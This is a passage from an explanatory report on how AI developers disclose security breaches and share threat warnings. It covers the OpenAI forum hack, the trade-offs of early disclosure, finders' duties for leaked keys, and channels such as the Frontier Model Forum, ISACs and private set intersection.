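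According to the newspaper, the executives had two reasons for this. The hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and the executives did not consider the breach a threat to national security because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

Some employees feared that a state such as China could steal the company's technology in the same way. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a memo to the board that OpenAI was not doing enough to prevent such thefts. OpenAI disagreed with his description of its security and said it had dealt with the incident and told the board before he joined.

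The first reason is a good argument against a public announcement, since customers had no passwords to change and no data to worry about. The second is much weaker. The FBI is better placed than a company to determine who the hacker was and whether they worked for someone else, and a private individual can also sell what they have taken. OpenAI could have reported the breach privately to the FBI and described the method of entry to other developers, which would have brought most of the benefits of disclosure without much of the embarrassment.

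OpenAI would probably still not have to disclose the same breach publicly today. SB 53 would not apply because nobody was hurt, and disclosure rules for listed companies would not apply because OpenAI was not one. If the forum contained personal data about employees or others in Europe, the GDPR might require a report to a regulator, but not necessarily a public announcement. The EU code might cover the breach as a serious cybersecurity breach, though its wording mainly concerns incidents that involve a model.

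### Whether to tell others early

The best reason to disclose early is that other people can still protect themselves. When an intruder steals customers' keys from a supplier, each customer can cancel its own, but only if it knows about the theft. In the Fireworks case, the attacker used one company's stolen key to reach records that contained more credentials, so each day of delay in disclosing could have exposed another company. Customers reasonably complain that vague warnings create a lot of work, because they have to replace everything if they are told only that "some secrets may have been affected". If the notice lists the keys and the dates, they can start with the most urgent.

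Victims can also compare indicators. Hugging Face's prompt public notice gave OpenAI a chance to recognise its own agents, although OpenAI took four more days to make the connection. Public notices usually leave out account names and network addresses because they might help other attackers or expose innocent people. For the comparison to work, companies also need a private way to exchange those details.

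Early disclosure can alert the intruder, who may then delete evidence, copy files faster or switch to a hidden way in. That risk is a strong reason for a short delay while the company finds all the entry points. It does little to justify staying silent once the company has closed them, or failing to tell customers while the intruder is using their keys. The company can warn those customers privately and set a date by which it will tell everyone else. California's personal-data law allows a delay if the police say a notice would hinder their investigation, and the SEC rule has an exception for national security.

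A private warning can be worthwhile even when the alert behind it is probably false. Suppose replacing a key costs a customer $500 in staff time, and a thief who used it could run up charges of $100,000, as thieves have done in a single day. If replacing the key would prevent the loss, the customer should want a warning whenever the chance of theft is above 0.5%. This calculation works only for occasional warnings, because customers will soon stop reading them if one arrives every week. The supplier should therefore say how confident it is and tell customers later whether the alert was real.

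Lawyers often advise waiting because an early statement may be wrong, and customers, investors or regulators may use it in court. A company can reduce this risk by stating only what it has confirmed and saying what it doesn't yet know. Concealing a breach can be far more dangerous than disclosing it early. In 2016, hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers, and the company paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme in return for a promise of silence. In 2022, a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime. AI developers have bug bounty programmes too, and should be careful not to relabel a theft as friendly research.

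On balance, the arguments for waiting justify a delay of hours or days and mostly concern the public announcement. They rarely justify keeping the news from people whose keys or data are at risk.

### What outsiders who find a leak must do

In the United States, an outsider who finds a developer's leaked key usually has no legal duty to tell anyone. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services but doesn't require them to, and a leaked key would not qualify as one.

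Some outsiders have a duty to report because of their role. Under the GDPR, a supplier that handles personal data for a developer must tell the developer about a breach without undue delay. California requires a business that stores personal data for someone else to notify the owner immediately after discovering a breach. Contractors and testing partners may have similar duties in their contracts.

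An engineer who receives a rival's training code from an anonymous sender may not have committed an offence by opening the message, but using the code could be misappropriation of a trade secret if the engineer has reason to know that someone stole it. The prudent response is to stop reading, avoid forwarding the file and call the company's lawyers, who can tell the rival. This may be the rival's first warning of the theft.

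Beyond these duties, security researchers follow a custom called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the owner privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes the details. For software flaws, 90 days is a common limit. That is far too long for a leaked key that still works, because a thief may test it within a minute or two of finding it. The finder should report a key immediately to both its owner and the service that issued it, because the issuer can often cancel it. GitHub automatically reports the keys it recognises to the companies that issued them.

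The finder also needs a second way to reach the company, since almost half of Wiz's notices to AI companies went unanswered or never arrived. In the United States, CISA and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can help researchers contact a company about a software flaw, and most other rich countries have a national team that does similar work. Going to a journalist may get a faster response, but it can also alert thieves to the key before anyone has cancelled it. A finder who demands money before giving the details risks prosecution for extortion.

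Developers can publish a security.txt file on their websites, which uses a standard format to tell anyone who finds a problem where to report it. Publishing the file takes almost no effort, but it works only if someone reads the reports and can cancel a key, even on weekends.

### How developers share warnings

The main channel between developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the forum announced that all six had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It doesn't publish individual warnings, so outsiders can't tell how many warnings members send or how quickly they send them. xAI and Mistral did not sign, and neither did the small hosting companies and software suppliers where several of the 2026 break-ins began.

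Those suppliers can join an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, a membership body that circulates warnings within an industry. One exists for information technology, and the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for another for AI security. Members often mark warnings with Traffic Light Protocol labels, which limit who may see them. A red label restricts a warning to the people who received it, an amber one lets recipients share it within their organisation and with clients who need it, and a clear one allows publication.

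In the United States, a developer can ask CISA for help with an intrusion, report a crime to the FBI, or contact the National Security Agency's AI Security Center about threats from foreign states. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute work with developers mainly on testing models, but those contacts can also help in an emergency. Telling one agency doesn't necessarily satisfy a duty to report to another. A call to the FBI, for instance, doesn't replace a report that SB 53 requires the developer to send to the Office of Emergency Services.

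Intelligence agencies may also have warnings to give developers. An agency may learn from intercepted messages that a foreign group has a developer's files, long before the developer notices anything. It can share the details with someone at the company who has a security clearance. Otherwise, it has to remove whatever would reveal its source. The developer may then receive little more than advice to check a certain server, and has to decide how much work to do with so little detail.

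Legal worries discourage some sharing of threat information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they exchange indicators of cyber threats under its rules. Congress let the law lapse in October 2025 and then revived it through short extensions, so companies must check that it is in force before relying on it. US antitrust authorities stated in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Their statement covers technical details such as a malicious network address, but not a discussion of prices or release dates between rivals on the same call.

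Rivals may still not want to show each other what they have lost. They can partly get around this by comparing hashes. Each company runs its list of stolen keys, suspicious account names and unfamiliar servers through the same hash function and shares only the results. If two results match, both companies know they have an item in common and can decide how much more to reveal. This works well for long random keys, which nobody can guess, but badly for ordinary internet addresses. The older and still common format has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so a rival could hash them all in minutes and read the whole list. A safer cryptographic method, private set intersection, reveals only the matches.
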